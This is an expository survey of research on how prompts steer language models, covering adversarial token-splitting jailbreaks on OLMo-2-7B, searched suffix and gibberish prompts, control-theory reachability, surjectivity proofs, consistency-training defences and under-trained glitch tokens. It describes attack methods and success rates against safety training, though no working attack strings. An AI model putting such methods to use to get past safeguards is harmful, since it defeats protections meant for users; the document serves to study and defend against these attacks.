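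A preference for simple rules can also lead to the wrong rule. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, study a learner that always picks the shortest rule consistent with its training examples. If the rule takes k bits to describe and there are n examples, then with 99% confidence its error rate on new examples from the same distribution is at most:

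(0.69k + 4.6) / n

For a rule of 1,000 bits and a million examples, that is 0.07%. The guarantee holds whether the shortest rule is the intended one or a shortcut that happens to work on the training distribution. In one of their examples, a model evaluates nested arithmetic expressions step by step, and the result of an inner step always equals the final answer in the training data, so copying that result is a shorter rule than doing the arithmetic. They prove that a model can predict complete solutions perfectly within the training distribution and still fail when given one of the steps on its own. In their experiments, models that read the whole solution did well on problems like those in training but collapsed on moderately longer ones, while models that saw only the current step remained accurate.

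The training data affect which rule a network learns. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) analyses a simplified one-layer transformer that has to find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what came after it. The transformer learns either this general mechanism or a shortcut that relies on position, depending on the statistics of the training data. The random values a network starts from can also affect what it learns. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) compares a transformer trained for one pass through a collection of web text with its own randomly initialised starting point. Their biases were weakly correlated, but the correlation was consistently higher than for networks that had started from different random values.

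*Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026) studies networks trained on many small invented grammars, each demonstrated by examples in the prompt. On new combinations of familiar parts, a transformer reached 95% accuracy and an LSTM 89%, about the same as on familiar combinations. But every function in the training grammars produced at least two tokens, and accuracy fell when a prompt demonstrated a function that produced only one, even with just as many examples. The researchers conclude that the networks were probably substituting new items into familiar structures without working out the new rule.

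### When someone chooses the tokens

Even a strong inductive bias leaves some failures, and an adversary can look for them. Wolf and colleagues tested this by giving 200 harmful requests to the chat version of OLMo-2-7B, keeping the wording the same and varying only how it was split into tokens. With the canonical tokens, the model gave no unsafe responses. With random splits that added 21 to 40 tokens, 22.8% of attempts produced an unsafe response. When an automated search chose the splits for each request, the rate was 40%.

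These rates are probably too high. Another model judged the responses, and when a person checked 56 that it had marked unsafe in an earlier round of the research, only 39 complied with the harmful request. The method also works only for someone who can submit tokens directly, for example to an open-weight model on their own computer. When someone types text into a chat window, the tokenizer converts it to the canonical form.

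The researchers also examined what information the network retained. They trained one simple classifier to recognise harmful requests from the model's internal vector at the end of the prompt, and another to recognise their topic.

| Tokens in the prompt | Harmful requests recognised | Topic recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 100% | 76.2% |
| Random splits, as many as in the search | 60.3% | 57.1% |
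| Splits chosen by the search | 31.7% | 58.7% |

The search damaged the information about topic no more than random splits did, but it removed much more of the signal associated with refusing. Adding that signal back artificially made the model refuse 78.7% of the requests that had previously succeeded. The model's inductive bias had therefore led its ability to read unfamiliar tokens, which the attack needs, to generalise better than its refusals.

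### Training for consistency

Developers can add the missing constraint by training on other splits, and Wolf and colleagues prove that it matters which part of the text they split. If they split the text that the model has to predict, the loss becomes:

loss on tokens = loss on the text itself + entropy of the splits + KL divergence from the true splits to the model's

The last term is zero for a perfect model, but the entropy remains. If each text has two equally likely splits, the lowest possible loss rises by 1 bit per text, because the model has to predict a random choice unrelated to the content. Randomly splitting only the prompt leaves the lowest possible loss unchanged, because the model does not have to predict the split and the split gives no information about the continuation. A model that responds identically to every split of a prompt can therefore have the same loss as one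 that responds sensibly only to the canonical split.

Their method, consistency training, uses two copies of the model. One stays fixed and receives each prompt in canonical tokens. The other receives the same prompt in canonical tokens and in eight random splits, and is trained to match the fixed copy. One version of the method matches next-token probabilities, and another matches internal vectors at the end of the prompt. Neither version needs anyone to write example answers. Training used 5,600 prompts, 28% of them harmful requests.

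Training OLMo-2-7B to match probabilities reduced the search's success rate from 40% to 2%, averaged over three training runs. The same kind of training reduced it to 32.5% with only canonical prompts and to 31.5% with only harmless prompts. The table gives results for three models, from a separate set of searches. The suffix attack instead leaves the tokens canonical and adds text chosen by a search to the end of the request. GSM8K is a test of school mathematics problems.

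| Model | Training | Success of token search | Success of suffix attack | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | None | 40.0% | 65.5% | 82.3% |
| | Match probabilities | 2.8% | 81.6% | −3.3 points |
| | Match internal vectors | 3.2% | 45.5% | −4.7 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 32.0% | 41.0% | 75.9% |
| | Match probabilities | 0.5% | 22.5% | −7.5 points |
| | Match internal vectors | 1.5% | 17.0% | −2.4 points |
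| gemma-3-4b | None | 38.5% | 46.5% | 74.5% |
| | Match probabilities | 9.5% | 73.5% | −9.2 points |
| | Match internal vectors | 4.0% | 24.5% | −54.1 points |

Both versions protected every model against the token search. Some of the protection carried over to misspelled requests, which neither version used in training. Replacing eight characters at random in each harmful request raised the original OLMo model's rate of unsafe responses from 0% to 19.5%, while the two trained models stayed at or below 1%.

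Matching internal vectors destroyed most of Gemma's ability to solve the mathematics problems. On Llama it had little effect on mathematics but cut the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 29.3 points. Matching probabilities usually did less damage, but it made the suffix attack more successful on two of the three models. The proof guarantees that the best possible model loses nothing by this training, but it does not cover how a real network will change on other inputs, where the results varied between models.

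## Experiments that turn unlikely tokens into the most likely ones

The token search on OLMo-2-7B kept the wording of each request and changed only how it was split into tokens. A search that can add any tokens can try far more inputs. Bhargava and colleagues used such a search to measure how many different outputs a short added prompt can produce, including outputs the model had ranked close to last.

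### Prompts as control inputs

Engineers developed control theory for machines such as engines and aircraft. A machine's state is its condition at a given moment, such as an aircraft's position, speed and heading. Engineers change that state with a control input, such as the angle of the rudder. The reachable set is the set of states that some input can bring about from a given starting state. If it contains every possible state, whatever the starting state, the system is controllable.

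For a language model, the state is the whole sequence of tokens so far. At each step, either a person or the model appends a token. Bhargava and colleagues list some differences from an ordinary machine, such as an aircraft. Tokens are discrete, so nobody can change a prompt by a tiny amount. The state gets longer with every token, whereas an aircraft's state always has the same number of coordinates. Only one party can write each token, whereas the rudder and the wind act on an aircraft at the same time.

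In these experiments, a prompt u goes before a fixed text x, and the model itself must generate the target y immediately after x. The target y is reachable from x if at least one prompt of the allowed length achieves this under greedy decoding. The definition allows u to contain y, so a plain request to repeat a word would qualify.

A model would be fully controllable if every output were reachable from every text, but there are far too many texts and outputs to check. The researchers therefore define a weaker property, which they can estimate on a dataset of pairs (x, y). A model is k-ε controllable on the dataset if:

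share of pairs for which no prompt of up to k tokens produces y ≤ ε

If ten tokens are enough for 97% of pairs, the model is k-ε controllable with k = 10 and ε = 0.03. This result depends on both the model and the dataset, since harder targets give the same model a larger ε.

The survey *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) also covers steering a trained model by editing its parameters or altering its internal activations while it runs. Someone using a chat window can only choose the input.

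### Three sets of targets

The texts came from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The models were Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, three open models from 2023 with roughly 7 to 40 billion parameters and no safety training. For each pair, an automated search repeatedly swapped tokens in the prompt for others that raised the target's probability. It tried short prompts first, then longer ones of up to ten tokens, and stopped once the target ranked first.

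Bhargava and colleagues chose the targets in three ways. Some were the tokens that came next in Wikitext after passages of 8 to 32 tokens. Others were the 75 tokens to which the model gave the highest probability after each passage. The rest were spread evenly over the model's whole ranking of tokens, from most to least likely.

| Targets | Model | Pairs | Reached with k ≤ 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True next token | Falcon-7b | 5,000 | 97.16% |
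| | Llama-7b | 5,000 | 98.64% |
| | Falcon-40b | 500 | 97.00% |
| 75 likeliest tokens | Falcon-7b | 1,875 | 89.39% |
| | Llama-7b | 1,875 | 85.49% |
| | Falcon-40b | 750 | 85.71% |
| Spread over all ranks | Falcon-7b | 616 | 46.43% |

The high figures for true next tokens are the least surprising, because a model often ranks the true token at or near the top without an added prompt. The figures for the 75 most likely tokens come from only a few texts, 25 for each of the smaller models and 10 for Falcon-40b. Because of the computation required, the experiment with evenly spread targets used only Falcon-7b, and the search made 286 of the 616 targets the most likely next token. Some of those 286 started at the very bottom of the ranking and needed a prompt of no more than four tokens.

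Among the targets that the search reached, prompt length hardly depended on the target's original rank, but this finding leaves out the 330 targets that the search did not reach. A token near the top of the ranking seems to be a good deal easier to reach than one picked at random. On Falcon-7b, the search reached 89% of targets among the 75 most likely tokens, but only 46% of the 616 targets drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary. These two tests cover almost separate parts of the vocabulary, which has about 65,000 tokens, because an even draw of 616 will on average include fewer than one of the top 75. The texts also differed between the tests, but probably not enough to explain a gap that size.

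The researchers also compared prompt length with the target's initial loss, which is the negative log of its probability given x alone. Targets with a low initial loss never needed a long prompt. For less likely targets, the initial loss was a poor predictor of prompt length, which might be as short as one token or as long as ten.

Longer prompts reached more targets. When the target was the true next token, the logarithm of the share still unreached fell roughly linearly with prompt length k, so each extra token removed a similar fraction of the remaining failures. Bhargava and colleagues leave open whether this continues beyond ten tokens.

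### What the percentages mean

If the search finds a prompt that produces the target, anyone can confirm the result by running the model on that prompt. A failed search is conclusive only for one-token prompts, because the search tries the entire vocabulary. For longer prompts, the search may miss one that works. Falcon's vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁸ ten-token prompts, and the search tries about 26,000 of them.

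The percentages are therefore lower bounds on the share of targets that can be reached, and the values of ε that follow from them are upper bounds. For Falcon-7b and k = 10, ε is at most 0.028 on true next tokens and at most 0.536 on evenly spread targets. A better search could lower both bounds, but many of the 330 targets the search missed may be unreachable with any prompt of ten tokens. The same paper proves that some outputs are unreachable for self-attention, one component of a transformer, but the proof does not extend to a whole model.

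The search counted a target as reached once it was the most likely token, which can happen at a probability of only 5% if no other token exceeds 4%. The percentages therefore do not measure how often a chatbot that samples its replies would give the target.

The outputs were also single tokens. To force a five-token phrase, one prompt has to make each token the most likely one, given those before it. Finding a separate prompt for each token does not show that one prompt can force the whole phrase. Familiar phrases may be easier to force than this suggests, because a model that has begun one will often finish it unaided.

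The figures also do not distinguish cases where making an unlikely token the most likely one was correct from cases where it was a mistake. The experiments measured how far a prompt can steer these models, and a high score is not in itself evidence of a fault.

### The loss on a token and the loss of a model

Bhargava and colleagues conclude that "prior likelihood-based metrics, such as cross-entropy loss" cannot guarantee that an output is unreachable. They conflate a claim about single tokens with a claim about whole models.

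The experiments show directly that, for a single token y, the probability of y after x sets no useful limit on its probability after u and x. Some target tokens rose from the very bottom of the ranking to the top, where a token must have at least the average probability, which is about 1/65,000 for Falcon. A few such cases would be enough to refute a general limit, and the researchers found many.

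The experiments did not test whether a model's average loss predicts how much of its vocabulary an adversary can reach. The paper's "base loss" is the loss on one particular target token at one position. It has the same formula as a single term of the training loss, but the training loss averages trillions of such terms. A model with an excellent average still assigns a very high loss to nearly every possible token at nearly every position, because the probabilities must add up to 1 and most tokens would make no sense there.

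A proper test would compare the shares reached on several models with different average losses but the same tokenizer, using the same pairs and the same amount of searching for each. Bhargava and colleagues do not report average losses, and they warn that tokenizer differences make model families hard to compare. Within one family, the search reached about the same share of true next tokens on Falcon-7b and Falcon-40b, and a slightly smaller share of the 75 most likely tokens on Falcon-40b. But Falcon-40b was tested on fewer texts, and two models are too few to show a trend.

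The formula for the loss implies that a low average cannot rule out a bad response to one rare context, but the loss could still be a useful predictor. Insurers cannot tell from a driver's age whether that driver will crash this year, but they still use age to set premiums because crash rates vary with age. Only measurements on several real models can show whether average loss is related to reachability in the same way.

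### A theory restricted to meaningful text

A few months before these experiments, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues applied control theory to language models in *Taming AI Bots* (2023), but with a much narrower range of inputs. They call a text meaningful if one could make it by cutting up, joining and completing passages from the internet. The text doesn't have to be true or sensible, as long as somebody could have written it. They also treat all sentences with the same meaning as one target, so an adversary who wants a model to express an idea can settle for any wording of it.

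They call a model well trained if every sentence it produces with more than some small probability is meaningful. They argue that a model meets this condition when its next-token probabilities are close to the true ones on sentences likely to occur on the internet. A low excess loss indicates roughly this kind of closeness, so the theory is about the same contexts that dominate the loss.

They leave out the rest on the grounds that a model given gibberish "operates out of distribution, which does not allow predicting the reachable set". Bhargava and colleagues object that people who build systems on language models cannot assume meaningful input, and that the restriction makes the results hard to use. They allow any tokens in both x and u.

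The objection is fair for applications, but the experiments do not refute Soatto and colleagues. Searching for a prompt shows what a model does with strange input, one pair at a time, and involves no prediction. The search found no prompt for 330 targets. Only a prediction could establish whether one exists for each of them, and neither paper gives a method for making such predictions for a whole model.

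Restricting the input to meaningful text also gives little reassurance. Soatto and colleagues define a model as controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting input makes the model almost certain to produce it. They conclude that a well-trained chatbot is controllable in the space of meanings, so a skilled adversary could steer it to any meaning without using gibberish. But they assume that the model's responses connect input meanings and output meanings almost one to one, with every meaning as the output of some input. That assumption already contains most of the conclusion, because it leaves the adversary only the task of finding the right input. The researchers say that an exhaustive test would be simple in theory but impossible in practice.

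They also point out that controllability helps developers, because if inputs can steer a model anywhere, a developer can add a mechanism that steers it away from unwanted regions, as a robot's path planner avoids obstacles. They recommend safeguards on the input as well as the output, because arbitrary inputs may draw out information that meaningful ones would not.

### Ordinary requests in place of searched prompts

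Most people try to control a model by asking it for what they want. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) measure how much of a range of outcomes such requests can produce. They replace the exact output with a measurement of it, such as its length or a formality score between 0 and 1, and divide the scale into a finite number of steps. They then draw requests at random from a chosen distribution, run the model on each, and record which steps the outputs fall on.

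This comes with a statistical guarantee that needs no knowledge of the model's internals. Suppose that a step on the scale comes up with probability s when someone sends the model a random request. The chance that n requests all miss it is (1 − s)ⁿ. With B steps that each have a probability of at least s, the chance of missing one or more of them is therefore at most:

B × (1 − s)ⁿ

For ten steps and s = 0.05, 104 requests bring this below 5%. If an outcome has not appeared by then, the researcher can be 95% confident that its probability is below 0.05.

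A similar calculation covers the starting text. The researchers repeat the procedure from many different conversation openings and include in the estimated controllable set only the outcomes that appear from every one. If an outcome is unreachable from more than a tenth of all openings, the chance that it appears from each of 57 random openings is below 0.9⁵⁷, or about 0.25%.

Control was often incomplete, even on easy tasks. In one test, the user asked for text with a certain formality score and replied after each attempt that it was too formal or too informal. None of SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the full range of scores within five turns. With five examples in the opening request, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B did, but SmolLM3-3B did not. The models also tended to overshoot, although the feedback included both the requested score and the actual one.

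A model's success on one task was a poor predictor of its success on another. When the models were asked for a sentence with a given average word length, again with five examples, the controllable set covered 61% of the range for Gemma3-4B, 18% for SmolLM3-3B and 7% for Qwen3-4B. When asked for an even or an odd number, Qwen3-4B was fully controllable and Gemma3-4B was not.

Model size made a clearer difference. Across Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the controllable set grew with size for formality, string length and average word length. Larger models also matched the requests more closely, though for formality most of the improvement came at the smaller sizes. Even the largest model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for scores picked at random.

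Cheng and colleagues stress that the guarantees hold only for the chosen distribution of requests. An adversary doesn't draw prompts at random. If only one prompt in 10²⁰ produced some outcome, the same calculation would require about 5 × 10²⁰ requests, while a search guided by the model's probabilities might find that prompt in minutes. The researchers checked by hand that some input could produce the formality scores they asked for, so a different prompt can produce an outcome that is missing from the controllable set.

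"Controllable" also has a more favourable sense here than in the experiments on Falcon and Llama, because developers want a model to produce whatever level of formality is requested. The Qwen3 result shows that larger models in that family respond to a wider range of ordinary requests. It does not show whether hostile prompts can also change the larger models' behaviour more, and the study did not compare the models by loss.

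### Longer outputs and improbable prompts

In experiments, machine-made prompts can also elicit longer outputs, though they work better for some targets than others. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Cherepanova and Zou, in which prompts were easier to find for short targets and for text from familiar sources such as Wikipedia. This fits the idea that a passage is easier to elicit if the model would partly predict it anyway.

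In their own experiments, they imitated an ordinary prompt by sampling its continuations and then searching for a different string of tokens after which the model would give those continuations about the same probability. They made such prompts for 17 open models and for a small model that they trained on children's stories with whole words as tokens.

The resulting prompts look like nonsense but are not entirely arbitrary. When the researchers removed one token at a time, a single token usually mattered far more than the rest. The influential tokens were often punctuation marks, and nouns were also common. Ordinary prompts showed the same pattern. Some of the nouns were clearly related to the subject of the original prompt, so the model may have been responding to familiar cues despite their unusual arrangement.

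For the two models whose training text was available, the machine-made prompts also contained more rare tokens than ordinary prompts did. Melamed and colleagues suggest, only as a possibility, that the models had too little training on rare tokens, which could give these tokens an unusually strong effect during the search. If so, there would be a direct link between how little rare tokens count in the average loss and how useful they are to an adversary.

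A simple classifier using a small part of the model's activations could also tell the two kinds of prompt apart with high accuracy, even though they led to similar outputs. A model can therefore behave in much the same way from two quite different internal states, only one of which is typical of the text it was trained on.

Rando and Vaiter (2026), in *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs*, report that inputs with no apparent meaning can steer models even after safety training. They also report that these inputs are harder to find than attacks containing meaningful text, and that the models assign them extremely low probability.

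The low probability is partly expected from the inequality that ties rare tokens to rare contexts, but it also arises because most of the strings available to the search are meaningless. At a perplexity of 10, there are about 10¹⁰ plausible ten-token passages, compared with 10⁴⁸ possible ten-token strings in Falcon's vocabulary. If even a tiny fraction of the meaningless strings work, they will vastly outnumber the meaningful ones that do, and a search that ignores plausibility will almost always end on a meaningless string.

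Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, make this point with Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability of a prompt u once the answer y is known:

q(u | y) is proportional to q(y | u) × q(u)

The usual searches maximise only q(y | u), the probability of the answer given the prompt. They leave out q(u), the probability of the prompt itself, so they don't favour readable text. The researchers tested this on 371 harmless general-knowledge questions with short answers, using a model of about 1 billion parameters that they had fine-tuned on similar questions. Starting from random tokens, three search methods found ten-token prompts that made the right answer about as probable as the real question did, or more so, but the model gave these prompts a probability near zero.

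They then sampled prompts in proportion to the full product. The resulting questions were mostly readable, and the answer was only modestly less probable after them than after the real question. A language model judge picked these prompts as the most plausible for 329 of the 371 answers. Some of the prompts were loose paraphrases that fitted several answers, and in two of the four main examples the answer listed beside the readable question is not the original one. So steering a model does not always require an improbable prompt, and the prompts in earlier experiments were strange partly because of how researchers searched for them.

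## Limits on what a prompt can force

A failed search for a prompt that forces a given output usually doesn't rule out that one exists, but a proof can. The simplest proof compares the number of possible prompts with the number of possible outputs, and others depend on how a transformer computes.

### Counting prompts and outputs

Under greedy decoding, each prompt produces exactly one output, so a set of prompts cannot produce more outputs than it has members. Write |V| for the number of tokens in the vocabulary. There are |V|^k prompts of k tokens and |V|^r possible outputs of r tokens, so for a fixed text x:

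share of r-token outputs that k-token prompts can reach ≤ |V|^k / |V|^r = |V|^(k − r)

With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, like Falcon's, ten-token prompts can produce at most one in 65,536 of the possible eleven-token outputs, and at most about one in 10⁴⁸ of the possible twenty-token outputs. Including shorter prompts raises these limits by only about one part in 65,000. The limits apply to every model, whatever its loss. The true shares are smaller because many prompts lead to the same output.

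Sampling loosens the bound only slightly. A single prompt can give a probability of 1% or more to at most 100 different outputs. Together, all ten-token prompts can therefore give that much probability to at most 100 of every 65,536 eleven-token outputs, or about one in 655.

Nearly all of these outputs are gibberish, but an adversary is more likely to want readable text. At a perplexity of 10, there are about 10ʳ plausible passages of r tokens. Ten-token prompts outnumber the plausible passages of any length up to 48 tokens, so a counting argument cannot rule out any of those passages. The argument starts to exclude plausible text when the output is about 4.8 times as long as the prompt. At 200 tokens, ten-token prompts can reach at most one plausible passage in 10¹⁵¹. A famous poem may be among the reachable passages, since a short cue is enough to elicit it from a model that has memorised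 it.

There are as many one-token prompts as one-token outputs, and there are 4.3 billion two-token prompts, so a shortage of prompts cannot explain why the search on Falcon-7b reached only 46.43% of the single-token targets spread evenly over its vocabulary. Any limit on which single tokens a prompt can force must come from the model's internal workings.

### How far a prompt can move one attention layer

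Self-attention is the part of a transformer that passes information between tokens. It receives one vector for each token and multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update token i, the layer scores every token by taking the dot product of its key with i's query and dividing by a constant. It then raises e to the power of each score and uses the results as weights in an average of the value vectors. An added prompt can change this average only by taking some of the weight from the other tokens.

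Bhargava and colleagues turned this into a theorem about outputs that no prompt can produce. The text x has m tokens with fixed vectors. An adversary adds k prompt vectors and wants the layer to output a particular vector for each token of x. The theorem proves this impossible if, for any token i of the text:

Pᵢ > k × e^α × σ_v × M_u / gᵢ

The symbols have these meanings:

- Pᵢ measures how far the text alone pulls the output away from the target. Take the layer's output for token i without a prompt, and split it into a part along the desired output and a part at right angles to it. Pᵢ is the length of the part at right angles.
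- σ_v is the largest factor by which the value matrix can stretch a vector (its largest singular value). σ_q and σ_key are the same for the query and key matrices.
- M_u is the length of the longest prompt vector, and M_x that of the longest text vector.
- α is σ_q × σ_key × M_u × M_x / √d_key, where d_key is the number of coordinates in a key. No score between a text token and a prompt token can exceed α.
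- gᵢ is the total weight that token i gives to the tokens of the text, before the layer divides by the sum of all weights.

The proof compares the most a prompt can contribute with the least it has to cancel:

1. The k prompt tokens together get a weight of at most k × e^α. The text therefore keeps at least a share gᵢ / (gᵢ + k × e^α) of the average.
2. The prompt scales down the text's contribution but does not turn it. The part at right angles to the target is still at least Pᵢ times that share.
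3. No prompt token's value vector is longer than σ_v × M_u, so the prompt's contribution is at most σ_v × M_u × k × e^α / (gᵢ + k × e^α).
4. To hit the target, the prompt has to cancel the part at right angles. If the amount in step 2 is larger than the amount in step 3, it cannot. Multiplying both by gᵢ + k × e^α and dividing by gᵢ gives the theorem.

A larger gᵢ lowers the threshold, so the theorem excludes more outputs. This makes sense because the more weight a text's tokens give each other, the less is left for the prompt. A sentence in the paper's appendix states that a larger gᵢ may make outputs easier to reach, but this contradicts the formula.

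Pᵢ is at most σ_v × M_x, because an average of vectors is never longer than the longest of them. If prompt and text vectors have the same maximum length, which is reasonable to assume in models that normalise vectors before each layer, then scores within the text cannot exceed α either. This means gᵢ is at most m × e^α, and the threshold is at least (k/m) × σ_v × M_x. The theorem can therefore exclude an output only if the prompt is shorter than the text (k < m).

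The condition is usually much stricter than that. The table shows the longest prompt for which the theorem could rule anything out, assuming a text of 1,000 tokens and the largest possible Pᵢ.

| Scores within the text | gᵢ | Longest prompt if α = 1 | Longest prompt if α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at the maximum, α | m × e^α | 999 | 999 |
| All zero | m | 367 | None |
| All at the minimum, −α | m × e^−α | 135 | None |

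If α is 20, e^α is about 485 million. With scores of zero, the text would need more than 485 million tokens before the theorem excluded anything, even for a one-token prompt. For a text of 32 tokens, the longest in the experiments on Falcon and Llama, the middle row would give prompts of up to 11 tokens if α were 1, and none if α were 20. Bhargava and colleagues note that the bound is loose when a matrix stretches a few directions much more than the rest.

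Even where the theorem applies, it rules out only particular vectors at one layer. Proving that a token cannot rank first would require ruling out every vector at that layer that leads the rest of the model to rank the token first.

### An input for every output vector

A whole transformer does more than average value vectors, and under different assumptions it can produce any output vector. A function is surjective if every possible output has at least one input that produces it. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, studied which components of neural networks are surjective for almost all parameter values, meaning all but a set with zero volume.

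| Component | Surjective for almost all parameters |
|---|---|
| Feed-forward network (processes each token separately) | No |
| Feed-forward network with pre-layer normalisation | Yes |
| Self-attention | No |
| Self-attention with pre-layer normalisation | Yes |
| Retention (a simpler form of attention, without the exponentials) | Yes |

Pre-layer normalisation, now standard in language models, makes the difference. The model rescales a vector z to a standard size, passes the result through the component f, and adds the answer to the original vector. Writing LN for the rescaling:

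output = z + f(LN(z))

The component receives only the rescaled vector, so the vector it adds to z has a limited length, while z can be arbitrarily long. For a one-dimensional example, suppose that the component always adds a number between −1 and 1, and the target output is 5. The output is at most 5 at z = 4 and at least 5 at z = 6. If it changes continuously with z, it must equal 5 for some z from 4 to 6.

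In higher dimensions, Jiang and Haghtalab use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. It states that a continuous function that maps a solid ball into itself leaves at least one point where it was. The proof has four steps:

1. Rescaled vectors all lie within some fixed distance of the origin. Since f is continuous, the length of f(LN(z)) never exceeds some number B.
2. Choose any target y and define a new function F(z) = y − f(LN(z)).
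3. The length of F(z) is at most the length of y plus B. F therefore maps the ball with radius B + (length of y) + 1 into itself.
4. By Brouwer's theorem, some point z* satisfies z* = y − f(LN(z*)). Rearranging gives z* + f(LN(z*)) = y, so the input z* produces the target.

The same argument works for a sequence of vectors and for a stack of layers. For a stack, one can find an input that produces the last layer's target, make that input the target for the layer before, and continue back to the first. The proof assumes only that f is continuous, so it holds for an untrained network, a model with very low loss and a model with extensive safety training. Surjectivity is not a sign of ability either, since a function that returns its input unchanged is also surjective.

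This doesn't contradict the theorem on self-attention, which fixes the vectors of the text, limits the length of the prompt vectors and leaves out the step that adds z back. Jiang and Haghtalab instead assume that someone can set every input vector to any value.

Jiang and Haghtalab tested the result on GPT-2 with 45 target sentences. Twenty, of 7 to 37 words, came from *New York Times* articles published in 2025, years after GPT-2's training. The other 25 were strings of 2 to 50 random words. For each position in turn, an algorithm started with a vector of zeros and adjusted it in 200 small steps until the model's output at that position matched the target. It found inputs for all 45 sentences, taking about ten seconds per token. In copyright disputes, people sometimes cite a model's ability to reproduce a sentence as evidence that the sentence was in its training data. Jiang and Haghtalab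 point out that a model can also output a sentence that wasn't in its training data if the input is unusual enough.

### Why the proof does not cover prompts

A chat user can enter only tokens, which the model converts to vectors using a fixed table. A GPT-2 user therefore has 50,257 choices at each position, while the algorithm could choose any point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The algorithm could also choose a vector for each output token. A ten-token prompt has to determine everything that follows it, so the counting bound applies. Jiang and Haghtalab acknowledge that their theorems do not directly cover attacks that use prompts.

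They also prove that surjectivity fails once a model generates two outputs in a row. Each layer can change a vector by only a limited distance, so over all layers the output at any position lies within some distance C of the input at that position. Suppose the model's first output vector, b₁, becomes its next input. The second output, b₂, must then lie within C of b₁, whatever came earlier, so no input can produce two consecutive outputs that are further apart than C.

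The same limit applies to the first output if someone else has fixed the end of the context. In the experiments on Falcon and Llama, the prompt came before the text x, so the vector at the last position was always that of x's last token. The output at that position must lie within C of this vector, whatever the prompt's length or vectors, so surjectivity does not hold in that setting.

None of this proves that a given token is impossible to force. C is the sum of the largest possible changes from every layer, and it may be so large that the permitted region contains a winning vector for every token. The proof for two outputs also assumes that the model feeds its output vector straight back in, whereas a real language model picks a token and feeds in that token's vector.

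Where the theorem applies, it does not establish how hard the input is to find. Jiang and Haghtalab argue that this difficulty would offer little protection, because an attacker needs to succeed only on some harmful outputs and may have a lot of computing power. They see the attacker's knowledge as a more important limit. Someone who has to specify the exact output already knows what it contains, so forcing a model to repeat it gives them no new information. But an attacker who can force only the opening of an answer may get the model to supply the rest. And if the output is a movement of a robot arm, an attacker may know exactly which movement would do damage.

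Some researchers take surjectivity, the property that every possible output has some input that produces it, as further evidence that safety training alone is not enough and that developers should also filter outputs. This evidence is strongest for open-weight models, whose users can set the input vectors directly, and weak for models that accept only text.

### Tokens that can never rank first

Even if an adversary could produce any context vector, some tokens might still be impossible to rank first. In its last step, the model scores each token by taking the dot product of the context vector and the token's own vector. For some tokens, there may be no context vector that gives them a higher score than every other token.

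If four tokens have the two-dimensional vectors A = (2, 0), B = (−1, 2), C = (−1, −2) and D = (0.5, 0), then D's vector is half of A's plus a quarter each of B's and C's. D's score is therefore always the same weighted average of their scores, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. No context can make D the single most likely token, although softmax always gives it some probability. The same is true of any token whose vector lies inside the shape that the other token vectors enclose.

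A model may be unable to produce some rankings of its tokens, whatever the prompt, because its vocabulary has far more tokens than its context vector has coordinates. This is called the softmax bottleneck. With four tokens and two coordinates, for example, only 12 of the 24 possible rankings can occur. According to Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, Demeter and colleagues (2020) showed that some tokens can never rank first and found evidence of such tokens in small language models. The effect faded as the vectors grew to 200 coordinates.

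Demeter and colleagues' test was approximate and could not handle large models, so Grivas and colleagues developed an exact one. A fast search first looks for a context vector that gives the token the highest probability. If it fails, a slower algorithm either finds such a vector or proves that none exists within a generous size limit.

| Models | Tested | With tokens that can never rank first |
|---|---|---|
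| Language models, including GPT-2 and BERT | 7 | 0 |
| Translation models | 143 | 13 |

The fast search needed fewer than 1.2 steps per token on average to check the language models. All 13 affected translation models came from one group of 32, and nearly all the affected tokens were single characters or odd fragments. Grivas and colleagues also checked random token vectors. With 10,000 tokens, they expect none to be blocked once the vectors have more than about 30 coordinates, and the vectors in real models have hundreds or thousands.

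Grivas and colleagues did not test Falcon or Llama. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) rely on the same result when they assume that language models can produce every output in practice, and they add no new test. The result also covers only the model's final step. It shows that for each token, some context vector would rank that token first, but not whether any text would lead the model to compute that vector. Grivas and colleagues note that some tokens may be very hard to produce for this reason.

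### Tokens that training hardly touched

In early 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins found tokens of this kind by accident. While grouping GPT models' token vectors by similarity, they kept seeing the same strange tokens near the centre of the whole collection, including usernames and pieces of code. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat one of the usernames, it answered "182".

Rumbelow and Watkins asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens. It failed to repeat a few thousand of them correctly. Given those in lists of 50, ChatGPT repeated all but 374. They classed 241 of the remaining tokens as merely confusing, such as "ysics", which ChatGPT completed to "physics". The other 133 or so made the models stall, insult the user or answer with something unrelated.

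Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, trace such tokens to a mismatch between the text used to build the tokenizer and the text used to train the model. Developers build the tokenizer first, often from a different collection of text. A string that is common in that collection gets its own token even if it hardly ever appears in the model's training text. The model then learns almost nothing about that token as an input. It does learn to give the token a lower score as an output, because every training step in which the token does not come next lowers its score.

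This leaves traces in the model's parameters, which Land and Bartolo use to pick out the most suspicious 2% of a vocabulary. They then test these tokens with prompts that make the model very likely to repeat an ordinary token. They count a token as under-trained if its probability stays below 1% on all the prompts.

| Model | Vocabulary | Under-trained tokens found | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
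| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 10 | 0.02% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 20 | 0.06% |
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 67 | 0.13% |
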